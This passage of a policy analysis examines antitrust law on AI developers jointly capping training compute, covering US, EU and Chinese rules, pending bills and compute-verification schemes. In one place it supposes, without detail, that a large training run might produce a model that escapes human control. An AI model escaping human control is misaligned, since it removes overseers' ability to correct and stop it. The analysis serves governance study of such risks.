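The antitrust risk depends partly on how the promise is designed. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers would learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too. Everyone would then investigate the danger, and work would resume once the models met set safety thresholds.

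Alaga and Schuett described four versions of this scheme, and Felstead's study assesses how risky each would be under American law:

| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells each developer when to pause | Intermediate |
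| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, with a considerable chance of per se treatment |

The promise between Alder, Birch and Cedar is a pausing agreement. They could try to turn it into the mutual-auditor version by each making a separate contract with the regulator. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would give the companies a respectable argument for the rule of reason. But a failure at one company would still stop work at another, so a court could treat the separate contracts as one joint restraint. The Supreme Court did something like this in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), where film distributors each dealt separately with the same cinema chain but knew the others had received the same demands.

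The cap also lacks the trigger that helps Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Under their scheme, developers stop because a particular model has shown a dangerous ability, and they know what would let them start again. Alder, Birch and Cedar would stop at 10^27 FLOP whether or not a larger model was dangerous. They could improve their legal position by promising to stay below the cap only until their models pass an agreed test, but the regulator would need more than a compute report to certify that promise.

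### The lawsuit against four developers

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the kind of lawsuit Felstead had warned about in June. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they argue a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, but don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

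Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and contains no leaked emails. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman answered that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. A day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI's joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun weeks before. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew about the legal risk, and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

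A developer that announces a conditional promise takes an antitrust risk. If Alder declares that it will stay within 10^27 FLOP for as long as Birch and Cedar do, and they declare the same, a plaintiff can call the three statements an agreement. The companies would reply that each made its own decision after reading the news. American law allows competitors to behave alike as long as they haven't agreed to, so the case may depend on whether the judge concludes that the companies agreed or that their executives merely share an opinion. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

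Damages could be large because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 million people pay $20 a month and a jury finds that a slowdown made six months of service worth 5% less. The subscribers lost $120 million, so the companies owe $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from one defendant, which could not make the others contribute. But $360 million is small compared with what a frontier developer spends on chips, so for the richest companies, an injunction forbidding the arrangement might matter more.

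### The certificate as information passed between rivals

Courts are more tolerant of companies exchanging information than of companies restricting output. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that exchanging price data is not automatically illegal, because it can make a market work better. Judges look at how concentrated the market is and what the companies exchange. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let an employee's lawsuit proceed against 14 oil companies that had shared salary data, even though they had shared it through a consultant.

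By those standards, a compliance certificate has some bad features. It would circulate among three large competitors, concern current conduct and name a single company. American antitrust agencies described a safer kind of exchange in their guidance on health care, which companies in other industries also followed until the agencies withdrew it in 2023. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be at least three months old and come from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of any statistic. Alder, Birch and Cedar could meet only the third-party requirement. Waiting three months would defeat the certificate's purpose, since a 72-day run would be over by then.

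The certificate, however, contains only a yes or a no, with no prices, customers or release dates. If the commitment were lawful, a court would probably accept such a narrow certificate as a reasonable way to check that it was kept.

If the promise were unlawful, the certificate would make the legal problem worse. Members of a price-fixing cartel are tempted to cheat, so cartels last longer when members can see each other's sales. A certificate would similarly help sustain a training cap by showing developers that their rivals were complying. Felstead argues that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defectors would make pauses effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

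The safest arrangement under antitrust law would therefore include no promise. A statute could require the regulator to publish the name of every developer that started a run above 10^27 FLOP. Alder could read the list and decide by itself whether to hold back, much as in voluntary pausing. But officials would then be publishing, without the developers' consent, information that secrecy law now protects. The developers could solve that problem by signing waivers, but a plaintiff would want to show those waivers to the jury as evidence of an agreement.

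### Why a regulator's blessing is not enough

A federal regulator that issued certificates would face little antitrust risk, because courts don't apply the Sherman Act to the federal government. The developers would not gain that protection merely by using a government office as an intermediary.

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials could not grant antitrust immunity by tacitly approving a program. During the Depression, oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and they argued that federal officials had known about the program and approved of it. Congress had created a formal procedure for exempting such programs, but the companies hadn't used it. Alder, Birch and Cedar would be in much the same position if a regulator merely encouraged them to cap their training.

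A legal command is different because a company that obeys it has not agreed to anything with its rivals. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Secretary of Commerce ordered Cedar to suspend a model's development, Cedar would not be conspiring by obeying. This distinction is sensible because Congress, when it orders companies to stop, has decided that the public should give up some competition and has set the terms. If an official only encourages them to stop, the companies still choose the size of the cap, how long it lasts and who may join, and they may choose whatever suits them.

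Companies may jointly ask a government for such a command. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint lobbying, even by companies hoping to hurt a competitor. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to act, so the request should be protected. The plaintiffs in California nevertheless cite it as an early sign of coordination, according to Huamani. The protection also would not cover any private deal the companies made alongside the request.

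A state can also shield companies from federal antitrust law, but only if it clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do. California's SB 53 does neither for training runs. A letter from a sympathetic state official would not meet these requirements.

### The position in the European Union

The equivalent European rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which can apply to American developers if their agreement affects competition in the EU. It covers a training cap more explicitly than the Sherman Act does, because its examples of prohibited agreements include those that limit "technical development".

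The European Commission used this rule in 2021 against BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group. The carmakers could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete by doing so. The Commission treated the agreement as a cartel even though it did not fix prices, and fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Alder, Birch and Cedar would have a far better motive, but they too would be agreeing not to outdo one another technically.

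An agreement can breach Article 101 even if the parties had a good motive. In the *Irish Beef* case of 2008, meat processors had agreed to shrink an industry that had too many slaughterhouses. The Court of Justice held that the agreement had the object of restricting competition, even if the processors only wanted to rescue the industry from a crisis. EU courts accept that a legitimate public aim can justify restrictions in some professional and sporting rules, but the Court held in its *Superleague* judgment of 2023 that such an aim cannot justify agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

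The remaining route is an exemption in Article 101(3), for which the companies must prove that:

- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
- the restriction is indispensable
- the companies still compete in a substantial part of the market

In June 2023 the Commission adopted new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with a chapter on sustainability that makes this exemption look more promising. The chapter covers aims such as reducing pollution and protecting human rights but does not mention AI safety, so developers would have to argue by analogy. Under the chapter, benefits to society at large can count if the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers in the market concerned, and nearly everyone who uses a chatbot would benefit from avoiding an AI catastrophe. The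 chapter also recognizes that companies may need an agreement when whoever acts first would be at a disadvantage, which is what the developers say about slowing down. An agreement can cover a whole industry if the companies still compete vigorously on something important, and under a compute cap they could compete on price, data and training methods.

Alder would have to show that a cap of 10^27 FLOP reduces the danger and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. This would be hard because there is no agreed way to calculate the risk from a training run.

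The same guidelines treat future production capacity and the features of future products as sensitive information. Under them, companies can exchange it illegally through a third party, and a duty to share some information with an authority does not excuse sharing more than the duty requires. The Commission twice fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organized meetings and handled data for chemical cartels, and the Court of Justice confirmed in 2015 that the firm could be liable even though it did not sell chemicals. A private auditor that issued certificates to AI developers might face the same liability. A public authority using its legal powers would not face the same fines, but the developers still could.

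EU law also distinguishes between requiring conduct and encouraging it. In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that companies escape Article 101 if national law requires their conduct or leaves them no room to compete, but not if it merely encourages that conduct. Praise from the AI Office would therefore not exempt a training cap from Article 101.

Developers must decide for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the exemption. They can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, but it would not bind national courts. If they are wrong, they could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The company with a turnover of €20 billion in the earlier example could be fined up to €2 billion, more than three times the maximum fine under the AI Act.

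### Guidance and advance letters from US agencies

American developers have several possible ways to reduce the risk:

| Route | Who has to act | Does it protect against private lawsuits? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law requiring the cap | Congress | Yes |
| S. 5105, the bill discussed below | Congress | Yes, if the companies prove their case |
| Agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The president and the attorney general | Yes, if the companies follow the approved terms |
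| New agency guidelines | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | No |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | No |

Felstead considers the cleanest solution, and the least likely in the near term, to be a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds. The regulator would then be enforcing a public rule, so telling Alder that Cedar had obeyed it would carry much less antitrust risk than policing a private agreement.

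Guidelines would be quicker. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of federal antitrust law, published guidelines on collaborations among competitors. Under these, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to restrictions that were reasonably necessary to a productive joint project. The guidelines also described "safety zones", for example for joint research where at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. Alder, Birch and Cedar would struggle to qualify for either, because their cap does not support a joint project and, if they are the leading developers, there may be fewer than three comparable efforts besides their own.

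The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and several respondents, including RAND, urged them to address AI safety. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 17 November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a special exemption for AI but thought guidance would be useful.

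One of those experts raised a more fundamental objection: officials who approved a restriction because it made AI safer would be weighing harm to competition against a benefit unrelated to competition. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this, and other industries would soon ask for the same treatment. Guidance could avoid the objection by explaining which kinds of cooperation do not restrict competition much. That would help with sharing test results, but a cap on training would still be a hard case.

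Developers could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether officials currently intend to challenge a particular plan. The three could describe their cap, the regulator's question and the limits on using the answer. They would have to ask before starting, since the department reviews only proposed conduct. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for urgent safety work. Delay matters less for a cap that the companies could plan well ahead, and the department can speed up its reviews. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it promised to answer public-health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

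Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. A favorable letter would have political value, and a judge might find its reasoning persuasive, but the four subscribers in California could have filed the same complaint even if one had been issued.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research projects rule-of-reason treatment and, if the companies notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict what the participants sell, and most agreements that restrict their other research, so it would not protect the cap. Developers could probably use it to build verification tools together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. That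 seems right for tools and tests, but much less so for an agreed limit on training.

### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president bring companies together to make "voluntary agreements" that help provide for the national defense, and it gives participants a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. Unlike section 705, it has no expiry date.

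To use it for a training cap, the president would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. Officials would then invite the developers to negotiate, with the government sponsoring the meetings and keeping records. Before the agreement could take effect, the attorney general would have to consult the FTC's chairman and find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years, and officials can end it sooner. If sued, a participant would have to show that it had followed the rules and the approved terms.

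Section 708 suits a shared commitment better than most of the alternatives because it could protect both the cap and the certificate. The agreement could state that officials will tell each participant every month whether the others have complied. Developers could supply their compute figures for that purpose, so the government would not need to reuse answers it had collected for another.

In the main precedents, however, the government used section 708 to increase supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to help companies make and distribute medical supplies, and the Department of Energy used it in 2025 for nuclear fuel. A lawyer could make the same critical-infrastructure argument here as for disclosure under section 705, but a court might think it strange to use a production law to limit production.

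The larger obstacle is that the president has to start the process. Trump rejected the developers' calls for regulation in September, according to Huamani, and the administration wants American companies to outpace Chinese ones. An agreement under section 708 is therefore legally plausible but very unlikely for now.

### What S. 5105 would allow

A bill in Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), addresses the problem directly. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Its text covers much more than Chinese companies' distillation of American models, which was the focus of much of the publicity.

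Section 3(a)(1) would let companies exchange information in good faith about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". Section 3(a)(2) would let them agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce such a risk. A cap on training runs is plainly such a limit, but it is less clear whether Alder, Birch and Cedar could meet the conditions.

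The companies would first have to identify a covered risk. The bill's list includes helping to create biological or cyber weapons, escaping human control, and improving autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of another listed harm. The companies could argue that runs above 10^27 FLOP might produce a model that escapes control, but they would need evidence, because the list doesn't include large runs themselves. As with Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a limit tied to a failed test would be easier to defend than a fixed compute limit.

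The agreement would also have to serve the "exclusive purpose" of reducing covered risks, which under the bill's definition means that any other purpose could play no more than an insubstantial part. This could be the hardest condition to meet, because a cap saves each developer a great deal of money and makes it harder for the others to catch up with the leader. If Alder's finance chief wrote in an email that the cap would let the company postpone a $5 billion data center, a jury would see the email and might conclude that saving money was a substantial purpose, even if the company had agreed entirely for safety reasons.

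Before starting the limitation, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the limitation's scope. The bill does not require approval or a waiting period, so they could file one day and begin the next. They would probably need to send a new notice if they later lowered the cap or extended it past 30 June, but probably not if they raised it.

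Officials would have to keep the notice secret and could not release it under the Freedom of Information Act. This would protect the developers' plans, but customers and smaller competitors might never learn that the cap existed. Officials could use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction, so the Antitrust Division could not use the compute figures in it to issue certificates.

How well the bill covers the certificate depends on which government issues it. Section 3(a)(1) covers exchanges between "non-Federal entities", a term borrowed from a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, where it includes companies and state and local governments but not foreign powers. A California office that told Alder about Cedar would therefore fit quite well. If a federal regulator issued the certificate, the developers would have to argue that Cedar was giving the information to Alder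 and the regulator was only passing it on, or that the certificate was part of the coordination that section 3(a)(2) allows. The European Commission would probably count as a foreign power or something close to one. The bill could not protect anyone from Article 101, whoever issued the certificate.

Section 3(b) would require any company receiving information to use it only for security purposes and to have reasonable internal controls to stop other uses. Alder could keep the certificates away from its sales staff. But the certificate is supposed to influence whether Alder starts its next large run, and the executives who decide that also plan its products. They would find it hard to plan products without using what they had learned from the certificate.

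Section 3(c) would make the exemption an affirmative defense, so companies that were sued would have to show that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. That is the ordinary civil standard, but questions about motive usually require documents and testimony, so the defense might succeed only after an expensive trial. Private plaintiffs could still sue over anything outside the exemption.

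*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization would stay illegal. But section 3(d) of the bill excludes them only from the permission to exchange information, and does not repeat the exclusion for agreements to limit AI. The exclusive-purpose test should still rule out a disguised price-fixing scheme. If three developers agreed for safety reasons to keep a fourth from training, however, it is not obvious that the bill would treat this as a forbidden boycott. Congress could fix the gap by adding a few words.

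Section 4 would let the attorney general ask a court to stop a harmful agreement. Even companies that proved their good faith would lose their protection from an injunction if the government showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. An administration that disliked slowdowns could argue that an American cap would help China develop dangerous AI first, so the exemption would depend partly on the views of whoever ran the Justice Department.

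The bill would still help the developers considerably, because they could argue about evidence and motive instead of making an argument that *Professional Engineers* makes very hard to win. The Just Security article supports the bill because agency guidance cannot block private lawsuits. It cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The article isn't neutral, since it was written by people who developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors. But if antitrust concerns prevent that discussion, they would certainly affect one about limiting training.

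The bill has not become law, and Congress does not appear to have acted on it beyond referring it to committee. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) shows that the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) recorded no further action by late August. The bill has support from both parties, and its House sponsors include Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act.

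### The case for keeping the law strict

Opposition to an exemption also comes from both parties. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Ferguson, speaking personally, said that all his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He suspects them of wanting barriers to new competitors. The administration has called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). From a different political direction, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls it "a ruse".

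They have some historical support. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment that would reduce it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The carmakers could say they were cooperating to solve a public problem, while the cooperation allegedly ensured that none of them would embarrass the others by solving it sooner. AI developers could similarly abuse a safety pact, for instance by agreeing to postpone an expensive safety feature until all of them were ready.

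Certificates have also hurt small companies. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a small firm sold a new device for preventing boiler explosions. People connected with its main competitor held positions in the engineering society that wrote the boiler safety code, and they helped produce an official letter suggesting that such devices were unsafe. The competitor's salespeople showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable for actions taken in its name. A regulator would be harder to capture than a committee of volunteers, but if it relied on incumbents to write the counting rules, a startup with an unusual training method could be refused a certificate for reasons that had little to do with risk.

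The cost of verification would have a similar effect. A startup might not be able to afford audits that OpenAI or Google could easily pay for. If large customers insisted on certified suppliers, a small company whose training runs were far below 10^27 FLOP could lose sales because it had not paid to prove that they were. A regulator could largely prevent this by certifying small developers from their cloud bills, as described earlier, at little or no charge.

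A more serious danger arises if a competitor refuses to join. Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar keep their promise and a fourth developer, Dogwood, announces a training run of 2×10^27 FLOP. The three could end their pact, or they could organize a boycott by asking chip makers and cloud companies not to supply Dogwood. A boycott would give them power over who may compete with them. Their motive might be sincere, since Dogwood's run could make everyone less safe, but only a government should have the authority to stop it.

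A lawful commitment is still possible. Opponents mostly object to broad exemptions and private control, and a narrow arrangement could answer many of their objections. It could let developers discuss only a stated training limit, let any company join on equal terms, require the limit and the counting rules to be published, and expire after six months unless officials renewed it. Government lawyers could attend every meeting, as section 708 already provides. S. 5105 contains few of these protections, and adding them would make the bill easier to defend.

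## Rivals who answer to different governments

Even a regulator with good evidence, legal permission to speak and protection from antitrust law could fail to reassure Alder, because a company will believe a certificate only as far as it trusts the issuer. The earlier calculation assumed that the regulator acts on every violation it finds. Suppose it catches half of violators, but Alder suspects it of concealing some of those cases. Alder starts out 60% confident in Birch, so it needs a regulator that exposes at least about 27% of violators. If Alder thinks the regulator would conceal more than about 47% of the violations it finds, a clean certificate will no longer persuade Alder to hold back.

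Alder could have grounds for suspicion even within one country, because a government may buy from a developer, be in a dispute with it or want it to beat foreign competitors.

### One government as customer, opponent and referee

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then disagreed over military use of Claude, with Anthropic wanting assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance and the Pentagon wanting access for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump imposed a government-wide ban on Anthropic.

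Judges have disagreed about the administration's motive. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to use wider powers to punish the company for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing. Morse expects the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

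The Department of Commerce matters more for certificates, because it collected the 2024 survey and would house the regulator that the FRONTIER Act proposes. On 12 June it blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, which Anthropic said forced it to withdraw them from everyone. Commerce lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies most of Anthropic's cloud computing and also develops its own models, had raised the cybersecurity alarm. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a regulator that certified developers would often get its tips from companies with an interest in the outcome.

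In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", explaining that the company had "done what we asked". The next day, Pentagon official Emil Michael replied that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

The case shows that an official verdict on a developer can depend on its relations with the government, though it doesn't prove that an American regulator would issue a false certificate. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, the dispute had nothing to do with compute reports, and one court found the Pentagon's judgment reasonable. Commerce's restrictions don't look like a vendetta, since OpenAI also limited a release that June at the administration's request. Still, if Cedar were refused a certificate during a similar dispute, Alder could not tell whether the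 cause was a large training run or the dispute itself. Lutnick's explanation raises the opposite worry, that a cooperative company might receive a certificate it had not earned.

Courts can correct an unfair decision, but slowly. Anthropic waited about five months for its first final ruling, long enough for a rival to complete two 72-day training runs. Legislators could do more to prevent unfair decisions by assigning certification to an agency that buys no AI, requiring it to send the developer written reasons, and having an independent auditor also sign each certificate.

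### What Chinese developers file

Suppose Alder, an American company, has a Chinese rival called Elm. Elm's main filing duties come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

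The algorithm filing follows an older regulation on recommendation algorithms. Within 10 working days of launching a service, the company submits its name, the type of service, field of use, type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. The security assessment is mostly about content. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies sample their training data for illegal material and test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions.

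None of these rules requires Elm to report its training compute. Article 19 of the Interim Measures comes closest, because it obliges companies under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of their training data. An official who knew the scale of the data and the number of parameters could estimate the compute with the formula given earlier. Outsiders can sometimes do the same. In December 2024, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13), or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, though the estimate depends on DeepSeek's own token count.

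The Interim Measures also leave out companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. If Elm trained a model only for its own researchers, it would have nothing to file under them. An American developer that did the same would largely be free of any duty to report to the European Commission. Chinese officials may well know more than the published rules require companies to report, since few Chinese companies would refuse an informal request from a ministry. But Alder could not treat this as evidence of Elm's restraint, because it would have no way of knowing what the officials had asked.

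### When both developers report to Brussels

The European Commission is the authority most likely to hold comparable figures for Alder and Elm. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk. So if both companies planned to offer their next models in the EU, both would have to notify the Commission, using the same counting rules and facing the same fines.

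The Commission is not perfectly neutral, because the EU also promotes its own AI industry, but it has less at stake than the US or Chinese government in whether Alder or Elm wins.

Its weakness is that the Commission may not be able to get Elm's training records. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without official approval. If Beijing regarded the Commission as such an authority, Elm would need permission to hand over the records behind its compute figure. The Commission could fine Elm for refusing, or restrict its model in Europe, but Alder still would not know how large the training run had been.

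### Why a government might vouch falsely

A regulator supervising Alder and Birch has little reason to care which of them trains the better model. When the rivals are American and Chinese, each government expects economic and perhaps military benefits if its own company wins. Either government could gain the most by letting its company keep training while certifying that it had stopped, because the other side might then slow down.

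The two governments' public statements make this suspicion reasonable. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said American developers had to keep their lead, as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, Commerce tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official reading those remarks would hesitate to believe an American certificate that Alder had slowed down.

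A certificate can also be false without anyone at the regulator lying. The civilian agency that signs it may not be allowed to know what the military or the intelligence services are training. The AI Act, for example, excludes AI systems made exclusively for military purposes. The regulator would therefore have to state when a certificate covers only civilian runs, and a rival government would notice that military and intelligence runs were left out.

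Governments could respond to these problems in three ways:

| Arrangement | Agreement needed | Access needed | What Alder has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each regulator certifies its own developers | Shared definitions of the cap and how to count compute | None abroad | The Chinese regulator's honesty and competence |
| Regulators exchange confidential findings | A confidentiality agreement, and laws that permit the exchange | The other regulator's files | That the files are genuine and complete, and that Alder's own file won't leak |
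| A joint body checks both | A treaty with inspection rights and a procedure for disputes | Data centers in both countries | The joint body's methods, and its ability to find undeclared sites |

### Each regulator certifies its own developers

Alder would report to an American regulator and Elm to a Chinese one. Each regulator would check its own company, and on an agreed day the regulators would exchange one-line certificates and pass them on to the companies. Neither company would have to reveal anything to a foreign government, and neither government would have to admit inspectors.

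The exchange could begin without a treaty, though both sides would need the same definition of a training run and domestic authority to issue the certificates. Some of the diplomatic arrangements already exist. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council published nearly the same text, except that the American version calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The two sides also planned to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials could in principle send certificates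 through the incident channel, but it is meant for accidents, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

The certificates would probably do little to raise Alder's confidence in a Chinese rival. Suppose Alder is 60% confident that Elm is complying, and believes that the Chinese regulator catches half of violators but would conceal nine out of ten of those cases. The regulator then exposes only 5% of violators, and a clean certificate raises Alder's confidence to about 61%. If Alder also needs Birch to comply, and a trustworthy American certificate has raised its confidence in Birch to 75%, the chance that both comply is only about 45%, well below the two-thirds Alder needs. Doubts about one Chinese rival could therefore undo a pact that would otherwise hold between the American developers.

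Signed certificates would still have some diplomatic value. If American intelligence later discovered Elm's secret run, the Chinese government would have to explain its own false statement, which is more embarrassing than a company's broken promise. Certificates would therefore help most when the other side already had a good chance of finding out the truth.

### Regulators exchange confidential findings

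Under a fuller exchange, the Chinese regulator would send its American counterpart the evidence on Elm, such as the compute figure, the records behind it and any inspection reports. The American regulator would reach its own conclusion and tell Alder only whether Elm had shown restraint. Alder could then rely on an agency it knows, and that agency could question the evidence, which it could not do with a one-line certificate.

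The AI Act's provision for sharing confidential information with foreign regulators, Article 78(5), gives the EU a legal basis for part of this. It sets these conditions:

- The exchange is necessary.
- It complies with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements.
- The other country has a confidentiality arrangement with the EU that guarantees adequate protection.

No such arrangement for compute notifications appears to exist with the United States or China. The article also permits an exchange but does not require one. If an American regulator learned Elm's figure from the Commission, it would need separate permission to tell Alder what it had concluded.

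This approach seems workable between the EU and the United States, whose competition authorities often discuss confidential details of the same merger after the companies sign waivers. If Alder had reported 6×10^26 FLOP to Brussels and 9×10^26 to Washington for the same model, officials comparing the two files would see that at least one figure was wrong. But merging companies sign waivers because they want their deal approved, and Alder would need a comparable reason to sign one.

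With China, the exchange creates a new danger, because Alder's file could end up with a government that wants Elm to win. A promise of confidentiality would be almost impossible to enforce. American officials would also need authority under their own secrecy laws to send the file, and Chinese officials would have the same worries about Elm's. Even if neither side leaked anything, each would see only the evidence the other chose to send, and a government willing to sign a false certificate could also leave a training run out of the file.

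### A joint body checks both

Only a joint body would let each side check for itself, much as nuclear inspectors do. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya, gives the most useful account of what that would take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the draft partly to invite experts' criticism.

The paper plans for the worst case, in which the party under inspection is a government colluding with all its domestic companies. Elm and the Chinese regulator would then count as one party, so a certificate from the regulator would be just another self-report. The inspecting side gets no more trust, because its government and companies may be working together to steal model weights, code and data. The design therefore has to expose cheating without exposing secrets. Applied to Alder and Elm, it would work roughly like this:

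1. Both governments agree on the cap, the counting rules and the exact form of the answer.
2. Each declares its data centers and lets the other side help guard and inspect them.
3. Monitors record what the machines do and send the other side a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record, but would no longer match if someone altered it.
4. The records stay in the data center. Later, the other side picks some at random, and the owner must produce the originals.
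5. A sealed system on the site checks the originals against the fingerprints and the rules, and releases only the agreed answer.
6. The joint body combines the answers and issues a certificate to Alder and Elm.

The last step is an addition, since Cankaya is concerned with agreements between states and does not discuss certificates for companies.

Checking a random sample can be enough because a government that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid being caught even once. If a secret run left 10,000 incriminating records and inspectors checked one record in a thousand, they would have about a 0.005% chance of missing all the incriminating ones. As with fines, deterrence also depends on how much a government would lose if caught compared with what it could gain by cheating. If the loss would be five times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is about enough.

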